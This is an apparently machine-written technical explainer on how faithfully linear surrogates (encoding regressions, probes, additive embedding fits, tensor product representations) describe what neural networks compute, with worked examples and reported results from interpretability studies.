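# How faithful are linear surrogates of learned representations?

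## What a linear surrogate is and how its match to a model is measured

A linear surrogate is a simple regression that stands in for something a neural network has learned. A trained network may contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell what they do together just by reading them. The surrogate replaces part of the network's calculation with a weighted sum of quantities that people already understand, such as a word's position in a sentence or the identity of the speaker in a recording. If the sum comes close to the network's own numbers, the network may be using those quantities. But a surrogate can match a network almost perfectly and still describe its workings wrongly, so researchers have developed tests that check more than how closely the two match.

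The target model is the trained network that the surrogate should describe. It processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and its entries are called activations. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, each of the 12 layers turns every short slice of audio into 768 activations. A person often can't interpret a single activation, so it helps to treat the whole list as a vector, a point in 768-dimensional space, and ask how the point moves when a known property of the input changes.

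An auxiliary variable is a known property, such as pitch, that the researcher supplies from outside the network. Speaker identity requires one variable per speaker, equal to 1 when that person is talking and 0 otherwise. Regressing a representation on auxiliary variables means looking for one fixed set of weights that best predicts the activations from those variables across many inputs.

### Two directions of fit

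Write h for the representation and z for the list of auxiliary variables. An encoding regression runs from the variables to the representation:

h ≈ Wz + b

Here W is a table of weights with one column for each auxiliary variable, and b is a constant vector. Each column of W is a direction in the space of activations. It gives the distance and direction that h moves when that variable rises by one and the others stay put. A probe, or decoding regression, runs the other way and estimates the variables from the activations:

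z ≈ Vh + c

The distinction predates its use on language models. The review *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* explains that, in neuroscience, an encoding model predicts brain activity from features of a stimulus, and a decoding model predicts the features from brain activity.

The two fits measure different things, and Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same speech models in *Beyond Decodability*. On the standard wav2vec 2.0, their probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (averaged over the classes, so that common ones do not dominate) and the speech sound, or phone, with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores do not show that speaker identity makes up more of the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and a probe may need very little information to do well. The encoding regression puts both on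 one scale. Shen and colleagues predicted the activations from all their variables together, then dropped one group at a time and recorded how much worse the prediction became. In the standard model, dropping the phonetic variables worsened the prediction more than dropping speaker identity. They also trained a copy of the model further to identify speakers. In that copy's top layers, the regression explained almost nothing without the speaker variables and lost almost nothing without the phonetic ones, yet a probe could still identify phones from those layers at better than baseline accuracy.

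Encoding regressions, which predict the representation from the variables, also help when variables overlap. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe that appears to detect nouns may only be identifying the word. An encoding regression that includes both word identity and grammatical category can show whether category improves the prediction beyond word identity alone. Category did improve it for wav2vec 2.0 and the text model BERT.

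### Where the practice comes from

Two lines of work made such fits common in the second half of the 2010s. One of them left the network's internal vectors alone and fitted its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. Take a classifier that assigns documents to topics. LIME makes many copies of a document with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, in which every word counts as present (1) or absent (0). It chooses the weights w that minimise

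Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's output on it, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and π(z) shrinks as the copy moves away from the original document. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation readable. In one demonstration the classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, and LIME's weights fell on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The surrogate had exposed a classifier that was right for a bad reason.

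Ribeiro and colleagues asked only that the surrogate match the model near the input in question, which they called local fidelity. They granted that an explanation can rarely be faithful everywhere unless it fully describes the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that the user cannot tell which cases those are. A surrogate can also agree with the model nearly always and still rely on different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race correlates with both in the data, and COMPAS appears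 to be nonlinear. A linear model can attribute to race an effect that comes from a nonlinear function of age, so ProPublica's model could not establish whether COMPAS depended on race. *How do I fool you?* (2019) extends the point to explanations that use entirely different variables from the model, which can still reach high fidelity when input variables correlate.

Probing developed mostly in the study of language. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained classifiers to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. They did not all agree on what a probe's success meant. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found that some took it as a sign of a good representation, and others as a sign that information is readable or extractable. Some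 also hoped that a linear probe, because it is so simple, would find only features that the network uses.

A probe can recover the correct label perfectly from a network whose answer never varies. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the network's last internal state equals the correct label Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A probe can therefore read the label directly from that state. The network gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of Z − 2. Since Z − 2 is either −2 or −1, class zero always scores higher and the network always answers "zero".

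### Least squares and explained variance

Fitting an encoding regression means choosing W and b, and the usual rule is ordinary least squares. Given n inputs with representations h₁ to hₙ and auxiliary variables z₁ to zₙ, it picks the W and b that make

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − (Wzᵢ + b)‖²

as small as possible, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a vector. Every activation counts equally in that sum whatever the later layers do with it, so the fit can spend itself on large directions that the network never uses. Many studies, Shen and colleagues' among them, use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

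The standard score for the result is R², the explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Here ĥᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for input i and h̄ is the average representation. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. An R² of 1 means an exact match, and an R² of 0 means the surrogate predicts no better than the average. For a probe, z replaces h in the formula.

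Under least squares, R² on the data used for fitting never falls when the researcher adds a variable, even a column of random numbers. With as many random columns as inputs, the match will usually be exact and worthless. To guard against this, the researcher sets some inputs aside (a fifth of them, in Shen and colleagues' case), fits W and b on the rest, and computes R² on the inputs set aside. Useless variables tend to lower this held-out R², which can even be negative.

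R² pools all inputs into one number, so a coarse difference between two groups of inputs can make it high. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which compares language models using the squared correlation r² (what R² becomes after the best straight-line rescaling). On a set of yes-or-no questions, the confidence of Llama 3-8B tracked that of GPT-4o with an r² of 0.66. Among questions with the same true answer, r² fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. Much of the overall match came from the models agreeing on the answer, and finer differences in their confidence matched less well.

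Fidelity is the general name for numerical agreement of this sort, between a surrogate and its target model on a given set of inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose that every input has two properties, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with even odds and independent of the other. The network represents an input as

h = 3·x₁·u + 1·x₂·v

where u and v are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The average of h is zero, so the variation to explain is the squared length of h, which is 3² + 1² = 10 for every input. A surrogate with x₁ as its only variable comes out of least squares as ĥ = 3·x₁·u. It misses the term x₂·v, whose squared length is 1. Its R² is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and fresh inputs of the same kind give 0.9 again.

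Suppose the network outputs the sign of v·h, the component of h along v. This component equals x₂ because u and v are orthogonal. Replacing h with the surrogate's vector makes the component zero on every input, so the output is correct half the time, which is chance. A surrogate built on x₂ alone has an R² of only 0.1 but keeps every output correct. Probes recover both variables exactly, since u·h/3 = x₁ and v·h = x₂, so probe accuracy does not distinguish them.

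| Variable in the surrogate | R² of a probe for it | R² of the encoding regression | Correct outputs after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| x₂ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100% |

The numbers are extreme by design, though trained networks also contain features whose share of the variance is a poor guide to their use.

### From a good fit to a proof

Researchers' tests of surrogates can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest test measures how well a surrogate fits the same data used to build it. A high R² on this test shows that some weighted sum of the variables can closely reproduce those data, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. A low R² is more informative because it means that no weighted sum of those variables fits the data well, though a nonlinear formula might.

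Measuring fit on held-out data largely rules out memorisation. Probes can also be checked with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 and Barez and colleagues recommend as routine. The researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success is weak evidence about the representation. Neither check addresses the COMPAS problem. Held-out inputs come from the same source as the rest and contain the same coincidences, so a variable that merely accompanies the right one will still pass.

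A surrogate can match a model by coincidence, and the match can then fail on new kinds of input. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the worked example's data, least squares gives the x₁ surrogate as ĥ = x₁·(3u + v), with an R² of exactly 1 on both the original and held-out inputs. Substituting the surrogate into the model also works, because x₁ equals x₂. But on new inputs where x₁ = −x₂, R² drops to 0.6 and the substituted output is always wrong. Such a failure rules out the surrogate as a general description.

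Passing such a test settles much less than failing it, because there are always more inputs to try. The blog post *how far can observation take us* examines this problem in a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A search over parts of the network found several that gave the correct answer for all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or stretching an input from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not settle which of the two best candidates was right. In a second network, trained without the noise, one part did better on noisy inputs and another did better on stretched ones. These candidates were parts of the network, but the same problem applies to a regression judged only by its agreement with the network.

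A substitution test involves running the network. The researcher puts ĥ in place of h, lets the later layers compute as usual, and looks at what comes out. A common score, which Barez and colleagues call loss recovery, is

(L_surrogate − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

where L is the network's error on its task: with the surrogate's vector in place, with the representation knocked out (set to zero or to its average, say), and with nothing changed. A score near 1 means that the surrogate kept nearly everything the later layers need on those inputs. In the original worked example, with the average as the knockout, the x₁ surrogate scores 0 and the x₂ surrogate scores 1. So the test catches the failure that R² misses, where a surrogate reproduces the bulk of a vector and drops the part that matters. It does not show that the network built h out of the surrogate's variables, as the version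 with x₁ = x₂ makes clear. The score also depends on the knockout. A more damaging one makes every surrogate look better.

An intervention tests the surrogate's directions. According to the surrogate, changing the variables from z to z′ should move the representation by W(z′ − z). The researcher adds this vector to the representation and compares the resulting change in the output with the change the surrogate predicts. Intervention faithfulness is the degree to which the two agree. In the worked example, flipping x₁ means subtracting 6·x₁·u, which leaves the output unchanged. Flipping x₂ means subtracting 2·x₂·v, which is a third of the size but flips the output. A related method, amnesic probing, deletes information instead of changing it. If a probe reads direction w, the researcher replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)·w, which has no component along w, and checks whether the network's performance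 drops.

Barez and colleagues point out that interventions can mislead whether or not the output changes. If it doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If it changes as predicted, the edit may have disturbed several features at once or activated a pathway the network doesn't normally use. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses certain requests. A successful edit supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the edit has located the refusal mechanism or that the result carries over to new attempts to bypass refusal.

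The strongest evidence is a proof about the weights, which covers every input at once. In the worked example, the proof takes one line. The output is the sign of v·h, and v·u = 0, so no value of x₁ can affect it. Proofs about real networks are seldom this easy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that can give guarantees about a trained model, or compress it without altering its behaviour. Many of the underlying problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently, and scale remains the main obstacle. A proof also establishes only the statement proved. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, so even a proof that a surrogate and a network always give the same output does not show that they compute it the same way. Showing that requires a proof that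 follows the network's computation step by step.

### What authors mean by "faithful"

A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it matches the target model's outputs and computes them in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, examines how this can fail in transcoders, which are simplified components that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. In the toy problem, the original layer computes absolute values as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Transcoders normally find the same solution. But when one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a unit, absent from the original layer, that responded to that input and produced the entire answer for it. Olah largely removed this unit by penalising differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and the layer,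 which measure how their outputs respond to tiny changes in the input. This amounts to adding small interventions to the training.

Olah also distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. A poor choice of variables for describing activations may be awkward to work with, but it will not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A component that has to compute something, however, can get the right values in the wrong way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a small logical network with a known mechanism. Transcoders spanning several layers matched the network's behaviour but represented its deep, multi-step circuits as sums of shallow ones.

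Other work often uses "faithful" in a weaker sense. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate locally faithful if its outputs match the model's near a single input. *How far can observation take us* defines "observational faithfulness" as equality of outputs on every input in a chosen domain. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often use a standard based on interventions, calling a circuit faithful if removing it damages a behaviour and keeping only that circuit preserves the behaviour.

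Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, combine four criteria in their definition of a faithful surrogate. They study networks that fill in missing labels in a table. They call a simple rule faithful if its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's, its chance-corrected agreement with the network on held-out data is at least 0.8, and it survives an intervention that preserves only the components it names. Their rules met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets for one network and 43 of 49 for another. They state that the rules are not claims about internal computation, so a surrogate that is faithful by their definition could still fail Rudin's, which requires it to calculate what the model calculates.

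These differences matter because one kind of agreement can be much stronger than another. Across all pairs of their eleven language models, Chlenski and colleagues found a median r² of 0.72 for the models' outputs on the yes-or-no questions, but only 0.45 for how those outputs shifted when the researchers deleted a sentence from the prompt. Loose wording makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of agreement. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A common case was probing results reported with verbs that suggest the network uses whatever the probe can find.

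## Embeddings rebuilt from known attributes

An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to an item, such as a word, a sentence or a customer. The simplest encoding regression approximates this vector using attributes that the item either has or lacks. Each attribute gets one fixed vector, and the surrogate for an item is the sum of its attributes' vectors. If embeddings work this way, the vector for a fifty-year-old woman is the vector for "woman" plus the vector for "fifty".

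The idea became popular with word2vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words near it. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to the one for "queen". Critics objected that such examples were cherry-picked. A regression over a whole dataset is harder to cherry-pick because every item counts towards the score.

### Solving AX = U

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, set the problem up with two tables. A has a row for each item and a column for each attribute, with a 1 where the item has the attribute and a 0 elsewhere. U has the same rows and contains the embeddings. The unknown table X has one row per attribute, which is that attribute's vector, and it should satisfy

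AX = U

With more items than attributes, usually no X satisfies every row, so Guo and colleagues used ordinary least squares, without the constant b.

Often many choices of X fit equally well. If every person in the data is either a man or a woman, and either young or old, adding any vector to both gender rows of X and subtracting it from both age rows doesn't change any person's sum. So the vector for "woman" means little by itself, but the difference between "woman" and "man" is the same in every solution. The pseudo-inverse, the standard tool here, picks the smallest of these solutions.

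### An example with four entities

Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for a young man, 3 for an old man, 2 for a young woman and 8 for an old woman. The average is 3.5. The women's average is 1.5 above that and the men's 1.5 below, while the old are 2 above and the young 2 below. The additive fit combines these effects:

| Entity | True value | Fit to all four | Prediction when left out |
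|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Old man | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Young woman | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Old woman | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Each fitted value is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 29, so R² is 1 − 4/29, or about 0.86.

If we leave out the old woman and fit the surrogate to the other three people, it predicts 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for her, half the true value, because age adds 2 among the men and being a woman adds 1 among the young. The prediction is also off by 4 when we leave out any of the others instead. The four squared errors total 64, more than the 29 from guessing the overall average every time.

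The problem is an interaction, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on another. Age adds 2 for men and 6 for women, but an additive model can include only one age effect. When all four entities are in the data, least squares spreads the discrepancy of 4 as an error of 1 on each, and R² stays high because the separate effects of gender and age account for most of the variance. The surrogate also has three adjustable numbers to match four values, so the in-sample R² averages 0.67 even if the values are assigned to the four people at random.

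The test has to leave out every example of the combination, because leaving out one person is not always enough. With a hundred people of each kind and the same values as above, the 99 remaining old women would pull the prediction for the missing one to about 7 and hide the interaction again.

### Measuring the match

Leave-one-out prediction repeats this for every row of the table. The researcher removes row i from A and U, solves for X on the rest, and predicts the missing embedding as ûᵢ = aᵢX, where aᵢ is the removed row of attributes. Guo and colleagues compared the prediction with the true uᵢ in three ways:

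- Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖². It depends on the scale of the embeddings, so it is hard to compare across models.
- Cosine similarity is ûᵢ·uᵢ / (‖ûᵢ‖‖uᵢ‖). It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths.
- Retrieval accuracy is the share of items whose true embedding is the nearest of all embeddings to the prediction. Hits@5 is looser and accepts a place among the nearest five.

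If all embeddings in a model point in roughly the same direction, any prediction will have a high cosine similarity to the actual embedding. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, predicted the embeddings of compound words such as "bookstore" by adding the embeddings of their two parts. The sums had a cosine similarity to the actual embeddings of 0.891 in BERT and 0.854 in a newer model from Mistral. But in BERT, randomly paired compounds were also very similar to each other. The distribution of the sums' similarities differed from that of the random pairs by only 0.289 in BERT, compared with 0.829 in Mistral's model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

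Guo and colleagues made their baseline by shuffling the rows of A, so that each embedding got some other item's attributes, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They call the result significant at the 1% level if the true pairing beats all 100 shuffles.

### Film viewers

Their main case was MovieLens, a collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. They treated it as a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations, in which each rating links a user to a film. They trained embeddings to predict the ratings, without using demographic data. They then sorted the users into 14 groups by gender and age and averaged the embeddings within each group. A second test added occupation, which made 241 groups.

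| Attributes | Reconstruction error (shuffled) | Cosine (shuffled) | Retrieval (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | 0.47 (1.11–2.11) | 0.998 (0.965–0.990) | 0.79 (0–0.14) |
| Gender, age, occupation | 17.87 (18.90–19.56) | 0.971 (0.962–0.968) | 0.23 (0–0.08) |

Both rows are significant at the same level, but the fit is much weaker with occupation included. The error is then only about 5% below that of the best shuffle, and the surrogate identifies fewer than one group in four. The smaller groups may be noisier, since they average about 25 users each instead of 430, or occupation may interact with age and gender, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Averaging also cancels most of the differences between individual users, so even the first row doesn't show how much of an individual's embedding is explained by gender and age.

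Shuffling tests only whether embeddings and attributes are independent. Rejecting independence shows that the embeddings carry some information about the attributes that a weighted sum can partly capture. It doesn't show that the attributes combine additively. With a hundred people of each kind, the four-entity example would beat practically every shuffle even though its attributes interact. Nor does it show that the recommender uses gender or age, which may merely correlate with taste in films. Guo and colleagues state that rejecting independence does not prove the alternative. They did not run a substitution test on the recommender.

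### Sentences, by model, layer and training stage

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) repeated the gender-and-age test, obtaining a cosine of 0.97 and a retrieval accuracy of 0.94. They also applied the method to language models, using 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark is labelled with location, theatre name and genre. The surrogate's input therefore shows that a sentence mentions a place, but not which one. The sentences contain 90 combinations of concepts, and the researchers averaged the embeddings within each combination before leaving combinations out one at a time.

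The table below includes the normalised cosine, which is the gain over shuffling as a share of the largest possible gain: (real − shuffled) / (1 − shuffled). SBERT is a version of BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings, and layer 6 is its final layer. The GPT row is for an OpenAI embedding model, and the Llama row is for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Embedding | Cosine | Shuffled cosine | Normalised cosine | Hits@5 |
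|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SBERT, layer 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| SBERT, layer 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SBERT, layer 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SBERT, layer 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
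| Llama | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| BERT, 40,000 steps | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| BERT, 100,000 steps | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| BERT, 1 million steps | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Shuffled pairings reached a Hits@5 of about 0.04 to 0.05, so every model beats chance by a wide margin. Which model is most additive depends on the measure. Among the three final-layer embeddings, Llama's has the highest cosine but the lowest retrieval accuracy.

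In SBERT, the additive fit improves up to layer 4 or 5 and then gets worse. In the final drop, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78, but the shuffled cosine falls even further, and the normalised score only falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Guo and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in the model's training task.

They also conclude that additivity emerges during BERT's training. The cosines support this, since before training the true pairing is no better than a shuffled one. The retrieval results are evidence against it, because the untrained network already scores 0.44, the same as after a million steps. The normalised cosine also shows no steady rise after the first 20,000 steps. The raw cosine rises, but so does its shuffled baseline.

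The choice of items matters at least as much as the model. In the 2023 work, Guo and colleagues built 1,000 sentences like "The cat sat on the mat" from ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects. Sums of three vectors picked out the right SBERT embedding 99.5% of the time. The fixed template and complete set of combinations make this about as favourable a case as one could design. When they rebuilt word2vec embeddings of 278 words from roots and suffixes ("weightily" is weight + y + ly), the cosine was only 0.44, and the right word was among the nearest ten 33% of the time. No shuffle did better than about 8%, so the sum captures part of the word's vector, but most of the vector lies outside it.

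### Ideal words

When the table contains every combination of attributes equally often, least squares reduces to taking averages. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, used this to decompose the embeddings of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space so that matching pairs lie close together. Take captions that combine several colours with several objects. The ideal word for "green" is the average embedding of all the green captions minus the average of all captions. A caption's surrogate is then

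u ≈ u₀ + u_colour + u_object

where u₀ is the overall average. Subtracting u₀ also settles the ambiguity in X, since the colour vectors must now add up to zero, as must the object vectors. An ideal word usually differs from CLIP's embedding of the word itself, because it depends on how the word behaves in the chosen set of captions.

Trager and colleagues tested the decomposition by classification. The MIT-States dataset has photographs of 245 kinds of object in 115 states. CLIP normally labels a photograph by comparing it with 28,175 captions, one for each pair of adjective and noun, and choosing the closest. The test replaced the caption embeddings with ones built from ideal words. Each caption's score is then the sum of a score for the adjective and one for the noun, so 360 vectors are enough.

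| Caption vectors | Correct pairs, MIT-States | Correct pairs, UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Separate captions for adjective and noun | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Ideal words label photographs more accurately than CLIP's own embeddings of separate adjective and noun captions on both datasets, and on MIT-States they are also more accurate than its embeddings of the full captions. Accuracy against the true labels does not measure fidelity, because a surrogate that is right more often than its target model must choose different labels in some cases.

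The decomposition fails where words change each other's meaning. An image generator given the caption "a photo of a green house" is influenced by the greenhouse sense. Given the sum of ideal words, it draws a house painted green, because the ideal word for "green" is an average over many objects, and with most of them "green" means the colour. The difference between the caption's embedding and the sum is an interaction between the two words. Trager and colleagues also found larger residuals for captions that contained idioms such as "cold shoulder".

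Some of the additivity comes from the wording of the captions. Even a randomly initialised text encoder produced roughly additive embeddings when captions shared words. For captions linked only by meaning, such as countries and their capitals, additivity appeared only after training.

### New combinations and bound attributes

Additivity is useful because it extends to unseen combinations of attributes. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that if image embeddings are exactly additive, two combinations per attribute value are enough to classify all the others. Being able to decode the attributes with a probe does not guarantee this.

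The embeddings of real models are partly additive. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured additive R² in CLIP and two other families of vision models. They kept only the directions that probes for the attributes use, and rescaled them so that a few large directions could not dominate. R² was about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a randomly initialised network. Models with a higher R² also classified unseen combinations more accurately, but this correlation does not show that a higher R² causes the better accuracy.

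An additive surrogate can fit embeddings well without capturing which attributes belong to which object. A red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere contain the same four attributes, so any sum of attribute vectors gives both scenes the same embedding. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports that such sums explained 83% of the variance of CLIP's text embeddings, against 39% for an untrained encoder. Accounting for position, as the surrogates in the next section do, raised CLIP's figure only to 84%. A separate vector for each whole object, such as "red cube", explained 90%.

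The researchers then subtracted the colour and shape vectors and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy for single attributes fell from 1.00 to 0.06, but accuracy for whole objects stayed at 0.99. The small part of the variance that the sum of attributes did not explain still contained almost all the information about which colour belongs to which shape.

Interactions between attributes can follow a simple rule, so Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh added products of attribute vectors to the sum and tested the result on colour–shape combinations left out of the fit. In small models that they trained from scratch and that could recognise new combinations, the products captured which colour went with which shape. When they fitted the same formula to CLIP, it recovered the individual attributes of new objects but almost never the right combination.

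## Sequence representations rebuilt from symbols and positions

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so a surrogate that adds up one fixed vector per word gives both the same total. It also fails to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, and sums of colour and shape vectors failed in the same way on red cubes and blue spheres in CLIP. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network that can reverse a list or put a sentence into the passive must encode order in its vectors, so a surrogate for those vectors needs variables for each word's position.

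### Binding fillers to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in 1987 as a way for neural networks to hold symbolic structures. They split a structure into fillers and roles. Fillers are the elements, such as words or letters, and roles are the positions they occupy, such as "subject" or "third". Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and it stands for that filler in that role. Adding up the tables for all the pairs gives one table for the whole structure. The surrogates in this section then use a matrix W and a constant b to turn that table into a vector of the same size as the network's:

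h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Let f be (1, 0) for "cats" and (0, 1) for "dogs", and let r be (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding only the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

The formula multiplies fillers by roles, but it is still a linear surrogate. For the list QMZ, with positions counted from the left:

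1. The pair "Q in first place" has the table f_Q ⊗ r_1st, which is the same in every list that starts with Q.
2. Applying W to a sum of tables gives the same result as applying it to each table and adding the results.
3. So each pair contributes a fixed vector, and h ≈ v(Q, 1st) + v(M, 2nd) + v(Z, 3rd) + b, where v(Q, 1st) is W(f_Q ⊗ r_1st).
4. This is an encoding regression with one 0-or-1 variable for each possible pair.

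It is therefore an additive attribute fit like those in the previous section, with filler-role pairs as the attributes, except that the pair vectors share parts. Every pair that contains Q uses the same f_Q, so the formula yields a vector for "Q in third place" even if no list in the data has Q there. How much this sharing restricts the fit depends on the sizes of f and r. If f has at least as many entries as there are fillers, and r at least as many as there are roles, W can map each pair to any vector, so the formula is as flexible as one with a separate vector for each pair.

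Additivity over pairs has consequences that one can check by hand. Writing TPR(QMZ) for the surrogate's vector for QMZ, and again counting positions from the left,

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

The contributions of Q in first position and S in second position cancel, which leaves V, M and Z in their positions and one copy of b. If the roles are positions counted from the right, the equation generally fails, because Q is third from the end in QMZ but second from the end in QS. Different choices of roles therefore imply different equations between the vectors.

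In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested such equations on the vectors of recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. Their networks copied or reversed lists of six numbers. A typical test, shortened here to three numbers, takes the vector for (2, 1, 7), subtracts the vector for (3, 1, 0) and adds the vector for (3, 5, 0). The result should be close to the vector for (2, 5, 7). Among all the lists in the test, the correct one had the closest vector 99.2% of the time.

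We can also recover the fillers from a tensor product representation. If no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Multiplying the table by u gives exactly the filler in that role. Zhang and McCoy used this to construct probes directly from fitted surrogates, and these probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way.

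### Handing the surrogate to the decoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, turned the formula into a method for analysing trained networks, now known as DISCOVER. Their networks had two parts. An encoder compressed a list of digits into one vector, and a decoder produced the output from that vector alone. The method has four steps:

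1. Train the network and record the encoder's vector for each input.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each element.
3. Fit f, r, W and b by minimising the squared error between the formula and the recorded vectors. The unknowns multiply each other, so this takes gradual training instead of a single least-squares solution.
4. Feed the formula's vectors to the original decoder, without training either any further, and count how often the whole output is correct.

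Step 4 gives the substitution accuracy. This is a demanding substitution test because a formula replaces the entire encoder and is fitted without using the decoder's behaviour. The score counts outputs that are correct rather than outputs that match the network's own. This hardly matters for a network that is always right, but it does for some of the language models below.

The table shows how five role schemes label the list QMZC. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify an element by its neighbours, with # marking the edge of the list. A bag of words gives every element the same role and so ignores order.

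| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Wickelroles | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

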